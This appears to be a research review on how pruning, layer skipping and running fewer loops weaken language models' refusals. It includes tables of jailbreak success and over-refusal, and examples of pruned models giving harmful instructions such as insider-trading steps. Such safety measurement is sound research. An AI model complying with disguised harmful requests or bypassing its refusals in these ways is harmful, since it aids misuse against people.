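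The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often has a d′ of 0, whatever its refusal rate. The gap between the two refusal rates depends on how readily the model refuses as well as how well its refusals separate the two kinds of prompt, because the gap has to shrink when the model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing. d′ corrects for this if the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, but a single answer can change it a lot when a rate is close to 100%.

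Healing with equal shares restored the original Qwen's behavior, including its over-refusal, and more than quadrupling the token budget barely changed the result. This is reasonable for a method that copies the original model's answers, but it means that healing won't also fix over-refusal.

The mix without safety data had a less expected effect: d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.6, most of the way back to the original 1.9. Examples of math, function calls, JSON and general instructions evidently repaired much of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They did not restore the original readiness to refuse. If pruning had deleted parts that served only refusal, healing on other tasks should not have helped this much. The result fits the shared-loss view better, at least for discrimination. (A few refusals may have slipped into the general pool, since a model that over-refuses wrote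 its answers.)

The damage-based mix produced the widest gap, 59 points. It gave the safety pool a small share of the budget because the raw scores showed only mild damage to refusal. That share was roughly 5% if damage on the planning questions resembled damage on the test, compared with about 17% in the equal split. A small amount of safety data may therefore be enough to restore a good part of the refusals without the over-refusal, but this is uncertain because Dhoka and colleagues did not vary the safety share alone.

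Refusal in SmolLM2 also changed with the mix. The model refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of harmless prompts with equal shares, but only 43% and 8% with a version of the planner. The planner's mix was also worse by the gap between the two rates, which was 35 points, against 54 for equal shares. The balanced score fell only from 104% of the original to 91%, so on its own it would not have shown most of the change in behavior.

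Healing changes how refusal compares with other abilities. With equal shares and 1 million tokens, all four models recovered 96% to 104% of their original balanced refusal score. Math recovered to only 15–38%, and to 29–58% with 4.48 million tokens. Math lagged even though its healing data came from the training half of the test benchmark, while the harmful prompts came from a different source than XSTest. Refusal evidently takes much less training to restore than math, provided that the healing data includes the right examples.

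An engineer who heals a pruned model only on general instructions, as in many pruning papers, will probably get a result closer to the planner's on Qwen, where the model worked better after healing but refused much less than the original. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning would not show the drop in refusals.

### Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) mainly studies models that skip layers while running, but it also tests two permanently shortened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with 24 of the original 32 layers. One used ShortGPT, the Block Influence method of Men and colleagues. The other used LaCo, which merges layers instead of deleting them.

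Li and Harris used WildGuard, a language model trained to classify answers, to label whether each response was unsafe and whether it was a refusal. This improves on matching phrases because an answer counts against the model only if WildGuard labels it unsafe.

| Test | Full model | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe responses to harmful requests** | | | |
| StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 73.2% | 25.9% |
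| HarmBench | 3.8% | 70.4% | 20.8% |
| JailbreakBench Attacks | 4.5% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 60.4% | 41.7% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 87.0% | 62.9% |
| **Refusals of harmless requests** | | | |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | 21.9% | 46.9% | 34.4% |
| XSTest | 4.4% | 76.8% | 46.4% |

Both kinds of error rose. The ShortGPT model gave unsafe responses to 60–87% of harmful requests and refused 47–77% of harmless ones. Its refusals no longer depended on the content of the request. Measuring only unsafe responses would miss this and make the model seem too compliant.

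WildJailbreak has both harmful and harmless prompts, so it allows a rough estimate of the refusal gap. If the judge never rates a refusal as unsafe, the ShortGPT model refused at most 39.6% of the harmful requests and 46.9% of the harmless ones. Its gap was therefore at most −7 points, which is within sampling error of zero. The same calculation gives a gap of at most 24 points for LaCo and 70 for the full model.

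Task scores fell just as dramatically:

| Test | Full model | ShortGPT | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 30.3 | 33.9 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 69.3 | 46.4 | 42.5 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense) | 72.0 | 58.5 | 61.1 |
| PIQA (physical commonsense) | 78.4 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 57.9 | 34.1 | 33.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.4 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
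| CoQA (questions about a text) | 78.3 | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| XSum (summaries) | 21.4 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K (math) | 70.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

On a harder math test, MATH-500, and on two programming tests, both shortened models scored zero.

How fragile refusal looks after ShortGPT pruning depends on which task score it is compared with. The model kept 51% of its above-chance score on PIQA, where guessing gets 50%, 13% on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K. It kept 97% of its TruthfulQA score, which on its own would suggest that the model's abilities were intact. Judging by the gap on WildJailbreak, refusal declined at least as much as any of these scores, but this isn't evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because the model also lost nearly all of its math ability and most of its above-chance knowledge.

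A developer who checked MMLU wouldn't have released such a model either. This matters for the selective-loss view, which concerns cuts that barely lower general benchmark scores. A slightly larger cut by the same method had lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score by little more than a point. The newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 37 points, so good results with the method on one model evidently don't carry over to another.

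Repetition makes the refusal figures even harder to interpret. On the harmful WildJailbreak requests, 98% of the ShortGPT model's answers and 89% of LaCo's fell into loops, compared with none of the full model's. The ShortGPT model's answers averaged 1,014 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024. A judge might rate a loop as unsafe because it repeats one harmful sentence, or count it as a refusal because it never gets to an answer. The reported rates don't separate these loops from fluent help or deliberate refusals, so they are weak evidence about how dangerous the shortened models would be.

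Comparing the two methods is more informative. Their models had the same depth, and their task scores were within 4 points of each other on every test except CoQA, where LaCo led by 8. Yet the ShortGPT model gave unsafe responses to 73% of StrongREJECT's requests and the LaCo model to 26%, and LaCo also refused fewer harmless prompts. This large difference in refusal favors the conditional view, though the evidence is weaker because both models mostly produced loops.

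### Half the layers, and a base model

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. Most of the methods zero scattered weights or store weights with fewer bits, but the comparison includes NVIDIA's Minitron models, which NVIDIA made from Llama-3.1-8B. Minitron-Depth has half the layers of the original. Minitron-Width keeps all the layers but makes them narrower. After pruning, NVIDIA retrained both by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

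A third model, LRC-4B, comes from Qwen2.5-7B through Low-Rank Clone, which compresses the weight matrices and trains the smaller model at the same time. It is a useful contrast because it isn't an example of layer removal.

Von Rad and colleagues measured safety with three tests from the TrustLLM benchmark. The first, the misuse test, contains harmful requests that a model should refuse, the second uses jailbreaks, and the third uses XSTest to look for over-refusal. Higher scores are better on all three.

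| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width | Qwen2.5-7B | LRC-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 71.8 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 30.0 | 51.6 | 86.7 | 64.3 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 15.8 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 28.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Misuse | 87.0 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 91.0 | 81.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 35.0 |
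| XSTest | 57.0 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 |

Minitron-Depth kept 99% of its MMLU score but only 41% of its misuse score, which looks like selective loss. Its average knowledge retention across six multiple-choice tests was lower, at 92%.

The result again depends on which task scores refusal is compared with. Minitron-Depth kept an average of 47% of the original model's scores on three reasoning tests, close to its figure for misuse. That average overstates how much reasoning survived, because it includes 83% retention on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. The original model scored only 33% on that test and the pruned one 28%, where guessing gives 25%. On the two math tests with free-form answers, Minitron-Depth kept 39% and 19%. By these measures, its refusals held up at least as well as its reasoning.

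A more basic problem with calling the drop in misuse refusal a loss is that the publicly released depth-pruned model, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base*, is a base model. NVIDIA retrained it on 94 billion tokens from a pre-training collection, to which it added a small portion of question-answering and "alignment style data". NVIDIA lists no safety training for the model and warns that it may give toxic responses, especially to toxic prompts. The width-pruned release, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Width Base*, is also a base model.

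Von Rad and colleagues don't name the exact checkpoints they tested. They say they used instruction-tuned models unless otherwise noted, and their original Llama's 87% on misuse fits a model with safety training. If the Minitron models were these base releases, the study compared a model that had learned to refuse with two that mostly had not. The fall from 87% to 36% would then be little or no evidence of what removing layers does.

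The width-pruned model makes this explanation more plausible. It did much better than the depth-pruned model on math (52% against 30% on GSM8K), but the two had almost the same misuse score. A shared lack of safety training would explain that more simply than two very different cuts that happened to damage refusal equally. Results from a test that asks for private email addresses count against this explanation. Minitron-Depth declined 65% of the requests, about as many as the original (64%), and Minitron-Width declined 84%, so the models could evidently decline some kinds of request, whatever their training.

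LRC-4B had a different teacher. *UNICOMP* classifies it as distilled from Qwen2.5-7B. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (2025) introduces the distillation method, which trains the smaller model to match the teacher's internal activations as well as to predict text, and used instruction-tuned teachers. The *Model Card for LRC-4B-SFT*, a version with additional instruction training, names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and lists four training datasets, none of which is a dedicated safety set.

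Even so, LRC-4B kept 89% of its teacher's misuse score, compared with 41% for the Minitron models. One possible reason is that a model trained to imitate its teacher learns some of the teacher's refusals, even when the training text contains few harmful requests. This comparison can't confirm that, because the two methods differ in too many other ways, and it isn't certain which LRC-4B checkpoint von Rad and colleagues tested.

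The combined safety scores hide these differences in refusal. *UNICOMP* averages retention over three safety tests, which gives 86% for Minitron-Depth, 84% for Minitron-Width and 72% for LRC-4B. LRC-4B therefore ranks as the least safe of the three, although it kept most of its misuse refusals. One of the tests, XSTest, measures over-refusal, so a model that refuses less of everything should do better on it, which can partly offset its loss of refusals in the average.

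The jailbreak part has worse problems. Human labels agreed with the automatic judge on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers, compared with all 13 for misuse. The published scores also appear to contain a copying error, since 13 of the 19 jailbreak scores match a score in the misuse column to two decimal places, often a different model's. LRC-4B's jailbreak score of 35.0, the main reason for its low average, matches the scores of two other compressed versions of Qwen exactly.

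These problems affect von Rad and colleagues' main claim about safety, which is that retained performance is no guide to retained safety. They ranked 17 compressed models by how much of each they kept and found no correlation (−0.04). Recalculating from the published scores, with performance as the plain average of the four ability scores, reproduces the −0.04, but replacing the combined safety score with misuse refusal alone gives a correlation of about 0.83.

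In this collection, models that kept more of their abilities also tended to keep more of their refusals of plain harmful requests. Only three of the 17 models are structurally compressed, so the correlation mostly describes other kinds of compression. Two of those three, the Minitron models, fall well below the trend. Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights zeroed by Wanda kept 66% of its average performance, close to the Minitrons' 64% and 67%, but it kept 90% of its misuse score. The Minitrons' weaker refusals could come from structural pruning, from NVIDIA's long retraining on general text, or from a starting point without safety training. Telling these apart would require pruning and retraining an instruction-tuned Llama in the same way and testing its refusals at each stage.

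## Skipping layers or loops while the model runs

An engineer can also skip layers or loops while a model runs, leaving the original weights unchanged. The same checkpoint can then run at full depth as a control, which avoids a problem with the Minitron comparison, where the full and shortened models may have had different safety training.

Whether a model loses refusal or math ability first depends on its architecture. Looped models, which reuse one block of layers several times, start helping with harmful requests at settings where they still solve most math problems. Ordinary models lose math ability before they stop refusing, as they did when layers were removed permanently. When trained modules choose which layers an ordinary model skips, the model can keep most of its task scores and still refuse plain harmful requests, but comply with jailbreaks much more often.

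### Running fewer loops

Azizi and colleagues studied looped models, also called recurrent-depth models. Such a model applies one block of weights repeatedly, feeding the block's output back in as its input:

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

Here x is the input text, hₖ is the internal state after k loops, and f is the shared block. After the last loop, a readout turns the state into a prediction of the next token. Every loop uses the same weights, so whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops each time, and fewer loops take less compute.

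Most of the tests used Ouro, a family of small looped models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. Versions with extra reasoning training have "Thinking" in their names. Ouro's developers trained it with four loops, so running it with two halves the computation. Azizi and colleagues gave each model 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts at every loop count, and a judge model labeled the answers.

Models run at reduced depth often write broken text, which a judge can mistake for harmful help. One answer about evading plagiarism software ended with ".com" repeated about 180 times, and the judge still marked it as harmful compliance. Azizi and colleagues therefore scored only coherent answers. An answer passed their filter if no more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones and no more than 2% of its neighboring word pairs were the same word twice. At full depth, 92% to 100% of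 Ouro's answers passed.

They also measured refusal in four ways:

- The model answered freely, up to a fixed length.
- The model had to stop reasoning after a set number of tokens and give an answer.
- For each prompt, they cut the answers at all depths to the length of the shortest one.
- The model wrote nothing. They compared the probability it gave to a sentence that begins to comply with the probability of a fixed refusal.

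The first three methods gave refusal gaps within 3.5 points of each other with two or more loops. The fourth gave evidence of the effect in the two 1.4B models tested, but not in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

### Which ability falls first

These are the results for free answers:

| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | GSM8K (math) | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 74 points | 7.9% | 78.3% | 92% |
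| | 2 | 57 | 23.6% | 70.0% | 88% |
| | 1 | 26 | 27.0% | 43.3% | 58% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 83 | 3.8% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | 2 | 64 | 20.5% | 69.2% | 99% |
| | 1 | 13 | 62.2% | 30.8% | 38% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 83 | 3.5% | 80.0% | 100% |
| | 2 | 80 | 5.4% | 78.3% | 100% |
| | 1 | 46 | 34.4% | 51.7% | 96% |

When its loops were halved to two, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its math score, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Testing only math would have missed this increase. When a larger model judged the responses, the rate rose from 2.7% to 16.3%.

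The fivefold rise in harmful compliance makes refusal look more fragile than it is, because the original rate was near zero. The refusal gap kept 78% of its original value, 11 points less than math did. The math test had only 120 problems, so sampling error could account for most of that difference, but not for the rise in harmful compliance.

The differences are larger at one loop. The table below gives the share of each full-depth score that remained. "Harm detection" is how well a simple classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal state, measured above chance.

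| Model | Harm detection | Math | Refusal gap | Refusal minus math (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 95% | 55% | 36% | −19 points (−41 to +2) |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 96% | 40% | 16% | −24 points (−43 to −5) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 99% | 65% | 56% | −9 points (−25 to +7) |

Refusal fell significantly faster than math in only one of the three models. That result is based on only 98 harmful and 75 harmless prompts, because most of the model's answers failed the filter. Without the filter, the difference is significant in both 1.4B models, at −45 and −43 points, but those figures include broken answers.

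Azizi and colleagues also tested Huginn-0125, a looped model that runs up to 32 loops. It had little safety behavior at the start, so they first trained it to refuse at full depth. It then complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at 32 loops and 19.4% at four. They give no math scores for Huginn, so these results can't show whether refusal or math ability falls first.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, had already reported fewer harmful responses with more loops, including at five to eight loops, beyond the four used in training.

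A looped model can also determine when to stop as it runs, but Ouro's early-stopping rule doesn't specifically protect refusal. It used at most 0.06 more loops on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. On Ouro-1.4B, it still kept a refusal gap of 70 points with 46% of the computation, compared with about 47 points for a fixed cut using the same amount. It had no clear advantage on the other two models.

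### Recognizing harm without refusing

To refuse selectively, a model has to detect that a request is harmful and then refuse it. Azizi and colleagues found that running fewer loops affects these two steps differently.

The classifier in the table above, called a probe, is scored by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Ouro-1.4B-Thinking it scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. Nearly all the information needed to spot a harmful request was present after one loop, even though the refusal gap had shrunk from 83 points to 13.

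In one example, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking refused to explain how to commit insider trading when it ran with four loops. With one loop, it still wrote in its reasoning that this was illegal and that it should give no instructions, but its reply listed the steps under a warning not to follow them.

A probe can detect information that the model does not use. Azizi and colleagues also cut Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, from 28 layers to 7. Its output was nonsense, but a probe on its internal state still scored 0.878. Experiments that changed internal states directly further support treating recognition and refusal as separate steps.

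### Safety training at random depths

Standard safety training adjusts only the model's output after the last loop. Azizi and colleagues compared this with a version that picks one loop at random for each training example and trains the output after that loop. Both versions trained low-rank adapters on the same 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 math problems.

| Ouro-1.4B | Loops | Harmful compliance | Refuses harmless | Refusal gap | GSM8K |
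|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 74 points | 78.3% |
| | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 57 | 70.0% |
| | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26 | 43.3% |
| Trained at last loop | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 74 | 80.0% |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 54 | 61.7% |
| | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 12 | 31.7% |
| Trained at random loops | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 80 | 78.3% |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 70 | 66.7% |
| | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 40 | 30.0% |

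Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful compliance at every depth, but the model trained at the last loop (standard training) also refused most harmless requests when it ran only one loop. Over three training runs, the gap between harmless and harmful compliance at one loop averaged 43 points with random-depth training and 7 with standard training, and the ranges didn't overlap.

Even so, the model isn't usable with one loop, because it still refuses more than half of harmless requests and solves under a third of the math problems. Two loops are more practical. At that setting, random-depth training cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% and lowered the math score by about 3 points, but it nearly doubled refusals of harmless requests.

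The benefit is less clear on Huginn. At four loops, random-depth training reduced harmful compliance from 19.4% to 4.0%, but the refusal gap was also smaller, at 38 points compared with 45 after standard training. Some of the added safety probably came from refusing more harmless requests.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tried a similar idea with less success. They trained Ouro on pairs of better and worse answers and averaged the training loss over all four loops. This is close to picking one loop at random, which gives the same loss on average. Jailbreaks succeeded 21.9% of the time on the resulting Ouro-1.4B, compared with 21.1% after ordinary training on the same pairs.

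These results don't necessarily conflict. On Ouro, random-depth training improved on standard training mainly by reducing refusals of harmless requests, which jailbreak success rates don't measure. Wang and colleagues reduced jailbreak success to 4.6% with a more elaborate method that gives later loops a few parameters of their own and penalizes unsafe answers at each of those depths.

They also found that more loops don't always make Ouro safer. Plain harmful requests succeeded less often with more loops, but jailbreaks could succeed more often. On Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks succeeded most often at three loops.

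### How far the looped results carry over

As a control, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B. With three quarters of its layers left, the model solved 0.8% of the math problems, and 22% of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent. Counting only coherent answers, it refused 97% of harmful prompts and 56% of harmless ones, though the second figure is based on 18 answers. The model was broken, so this cut provides little evidence about which ability fails first.

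They then tried smaller cuts, on two ordinary models with 28 layers each:

| Model | Layers removed | Math kept | Refusal gap kept | Refusal minus math (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 86.4% | 97.5% | +11 points (−7 to +29) |
| | 2 | 62.5% | 89.4% | +27 points (+8 to +47) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 51.3% | 80.9% | +30 points (+6 to +57) |
| | 2 | 21.3% | 73.0% | +52 points (+28 to +78) |

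Math performance fell first here. Dhoka and colleagues found the same order after permanently removing layers from four small models, so results from looped models don't reliably predict how depth pruning affects an ordinary model.

One likely reason is that a looped model's readout can use the state after any loop, whereas an ordinary model's readout is trained on the last layer's output. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that when a 24-layer model produced every token from layer 12, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 178 and the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

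The choice of layers matters too. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary models lose much less performance from skipping layers than from stopping early. Azizi and colleagues don't specify which layers they removed. If they removed the last ones, removing layers from elsewhere in the model might have preserved more math ability.

Stopping early doesn't always weaken safety. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) found that Llama models with specially trained early exits complied with adversarial prompts less often at shallow exits than at full depth, though their task scores were also lower at those exits.

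### Skipping layers token by token

An ordinary model can skip layers and still work if small modules are added to it. *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduced FlexiDepth, which adds two such modules, a router and an adapter, to each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The router decides, for each token, whether to run the layer or skip it. If the token skips the layer, the adapter adjusts its vector instead, which takes little compute. The model still computes the information that later tokens need to attend to that token.

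The original weights stay frozen, and only the routers and adapters learn. Their training loss combines ordinary next-token prediction with a penalty on depth:

loss = prediction loss + α × average of (layers used per token)²

The constant α sets how strongly training favors skipping. With about 8 of 32 layers skipped, FlexiDepth's average score on six benchmarks was 100.7% of the original model's. DiffSkip (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) works similarly but skips only the MLP half of a layer.

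Li and Harris tested what this does to refusal. The table also includes SafeDepth, their own safety-trained router, which comes up again below.

| Test | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe responses to harmful requests** | | | | |
| StrongREJECT | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench | 3.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 31.3% | 30.2% |
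| JailbreakBench Attacks | 4.5% | 41.0% | 34.5% | 21.0% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.0% | 55.4% | 45.6% | 25.3% |
| **Refusals of harmless requests** | | | | |
| WildJailbreak, harmless part | 21.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| **Task scores** | | | | |
| MMLU | 67.0 | 65.5 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| GSM8K | 70.4 | 65.7 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 55.3 | 44.7 | 24.9 | 50.1 |

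FlexiDepth kept 93% of its math score and nearly all of its knowledge score, but its rate of unsafe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 8.33% to 41.67%. Only 4% of its WildJailbreak answers got stuck repeating text, so broken text can't explain the rise. This is stronger evidence for a selective loss of safety than the results for permanently shortened models, which also lost most of their other abilities.

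However, the loss is mostly confined to jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, which consists of direct requests for harmful help, FlexiDepth gave unsafe responses only 1.6% of the time. It could still refuse, but disguised requests bypassed its refusals much more easily.

DiffSkip's rise to 31.25% on WildJailbreak is harder to interpret, because 92% of its answers there went into loops.

Skipping layers also failed to save computation on harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth used 78% more computation than the full model because it wrote long answers where the full model wrote short refusals. Even on ordinary requests, *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) found that FlexiDepth was 1.9% slower per token than running every layer.

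### Which skipped layers matter

Li and Harris then made FlexiDepth run the layers it would have skipped, either while it read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or throughout:

| Layers restored | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, HarmBench | Refuses harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
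| Throughout | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Most of the damage to refusal behavior happens while the model reads the prompt. Potraghloo and colleagues found something similar in mixture-of-experts models, where using all the experts for the prompt and first token prevented nearly all the extra harmful compliance. But restoring layers only for the prompt also more than doubled refusals of harmless requests.

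Li and Harris also restored one layer at a time while FlexiDepth read the prompt. In this smaller test, 50.0% of the model's responses were unsafe before any layer was restored. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 lowered the rate to 21.9%, restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. They report that restoring some layers made answers less safe, so more computation doesn't always help. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, in which one answer changes the rate by about 3 points, so small increases may be noise.

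Here too, the model sometimes registered a prompt as harmful but still gave a harmful answer. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with a score of 0.946. FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 layers, so skipping can't have affected that reading. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as harmful at layer 20 and ended in a harmful answer. In one case, the model refused to write a fake news report but complied when layer 21 alone was skipped.

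### Skipping or instruction training?

FlexiDepth's routers and adapters were trained on Tulu-v2, an instruction dataset that Ivison, Wang and colleagues assembled to train general assistants (*Camels in a Changing Climate*, 2023). The added modules may have learned to comply from this data, in which case skipping layers contributed little to the compliance.

The restoration test rules out part of this explanation. With every layer running, FlexiDepth gave 7.6% unsafe responses on WildJailbreak, close to the original model's 8.3%. The comparison is approximate because the percentages imply different numbers of prompts. The original weights evidently kept their safety behavior, and the routers did little harm when nothing was skipped. But restoring a layer also disables its adapter, so the test can't separate the effect of the missing computation from the effect of what the adapters learned.

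The added training seems to have done more than make up for skipped layers. FlexiDepth scored 73.0 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, while the full model scored 69.3. Luo and colleagues noticed such gains and compared FlexiDepth with a full-depth Llama 3 model trained on the same data. That model solved 55% of GSM8K, while FlexiDepth solved 70% with four layers skipped, so they concluded that the data alone didn't explain the gains. Measuring that full-depth model's refusals would also help settle the safety question.

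The same doubt applies to Router-Tuning, another skipping method, which Li and Harris tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When it skipped whole layers, unsafe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 1.9% to 69.0%, while the GSM8K score rose slightly, from 70.7 to 72.0. HellaSwag rose by almost 6 points, which skipping alone is unlikely to explain.

Two results suggest that the skipping itself still matters. Ouro lost refusals with no added modules. When Li and Harris retrained only the router in SafeDepth, leaving its adapters unchanged, the model became safer, so it matters which layers run. How much the adapters contribute remains uncertain. A direct test would be to train the adapters to copy the full layers' outputs on harmful prompts too, and then skip the same layers as before.

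(There is also some doubt about which training data applies. The developers have since updated FlexiDepth's training method and datasets, according to *FlexiDepth-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, the released model's card.)

### A router trained on safety

SafeDepth has routers at all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its training starts much like FlexiDepth's. The adapters first learn to imitate the layers they replace. The routers and adapters then train together on Tulu-v2 to save computation while keeping predictions close to the full model's.

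In the safety training that follows, when the model gives an unsafe answer, the procedure reverses the skip-or-run decision at one layer for every prompt token and generates the whole answer again. If the new answer is safe, the procedure repeats the test one token at a time to find which decisions matter. If no single change works, it tries combinations. It also checks harmless requests for new refusals.

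The router then learns to prefer the changes that worked:

loss = −log [ sum of exp(S) over successful changes / sum of exp(S) over all tested changes ]

S is the router's score for a change. If the procedure tests four changes, one succeeds, and all have equal scores, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. If the successful change scores 2 points higher than the rest, the loss falls to about 0.34. This stage trains only the router. Once trained, the router picks the layers directly, without a safety judge or repeated answers.

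This step reduced unsafe responses on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.2% and refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 15.2% to 4.0%, while the GSM8K score fell by about a point. The model therefore got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on these tests, rather than just refusing more.

SafeDepth undid about 65% of FlexiDepth's increase in unsafe responses on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, 55% on JailbreakBench Attacks and 34% on WildJailbreak. The recovery was smallest on WildJailbreak even though the safety training used requests from that dataset, and SafeDepth still gave unsafe responses on it more than three times as often as the full model. SafeDepth also kept 81% of the full model's above-chance MMLU score, compared with 97% for FlexiDepth.

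## Removing attention heads and channels

Disabling a small, carefully chosen set of attention heads or channels can greatly weaken refusal. Ordinary width pruning won't necessarily do the same, because it chooses what to remove by how useful each part is on general text. Only one of the studies below compares this selection method with random removal, and it doesn't measure general capability. It is still uncertain whether ordinary pruning tends to remove the heads and channels that refusal depends on most.

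### Pruning channels batch by batch

Patel and colleagues started from Le and colleagues' Probe Pruning, which chooses which channels to skip for each batch of prompts. It doesn't delete the channels permanently, so it saves computation but not memory. The method first runs a small sample of the batch's tokens a few layers ahead to estimate which channels matter for these prompts. It combines this estimate with activation records from web text, then runs the whole batch without the lowest-scoring channels.

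The method prunes only the channels that feed the output projection in attention and the down projection in the MLP, and it leaves the first six and last three layers intact. In Llama-2-7B, 23 of the 32 layers can be pruned, so a 30% pruning ratio in those layers removes about 22% of the model's channels for any one batch.

Their own version, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), keeps two more records: how active each channel is on harmful prompts, and how active it is on harmless ones. Both sets of prompts come from WildJailbreak. For a new batch, the method converts the channels' activity into shares that add up to 1, and measures how far these shares are from each record with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

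KL(p, q) = Σ p꜀ · log(p꜀ / q꜀)

Here p꜀ is channel c's share of the current activity, and q꜀ is its share in the record. Suppose two channels account for 60% and 40% of the current activity, 50% each in the harmful record, and 90% and 10% in the harmless one. The divergence is 0.02 from the harmful record and 0.31 from the harmless one, so the batch looks harmful.

When the current activity is closer to the harmful record by a set margin, AAPP keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels, and chooses the rest by the ordinary score. In a Llama-2-7B MLP with 11,008 channels, 30% pruning leaves 7,706 channels, of which up to 3,302 are kept for their activity on harmful prompts. If the activity isn't close enough to the harmful record, AAPP chooses all the channels by the ordinary score.

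(The printed formula has the opposite sign and would protect these channels when the batch looks harmless. The accompanying diagram describes the rule as above, so this is probably a misprint.)

AAPP ranks the reserved channels by their activity on harmful prompts, without comparing it to their activity on harmless ones. A highly ranked channel therefore isn't necessarily important for refusal. It may be just as active on all other prompts, in which case the ordinary score would probably keep it anyway.

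### Refusal after channel pruning

Patel and colleagues tested three chat models on WildJailbreak prompts that they had not used for the records. At 30% pruning, they report these refusal rates for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| AAPP | 57% |
| Probe Pruning | 38% |
| Random pruning | 32% |

The model's name is uncertain because the text lists two different sets of gains for Llama-2-7B-chat and none for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was also in the experiment. One set must belong to Qwen. The gains are relative, so the first row lists the rise from 38% to 57% as 50%.

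| Model, as named in the text | AAPP's gain over Probe Pruning | AAPP's gain over random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50% | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (again) | 37% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 13% | 48% |

These gains imply that ordinary Probe Pruning kept between 18% and 31% more refusals than random pruning in all three models. If low-scoring channels contributed disproportionately to refusal, removing them should have reduced refusals more than removing random ones.

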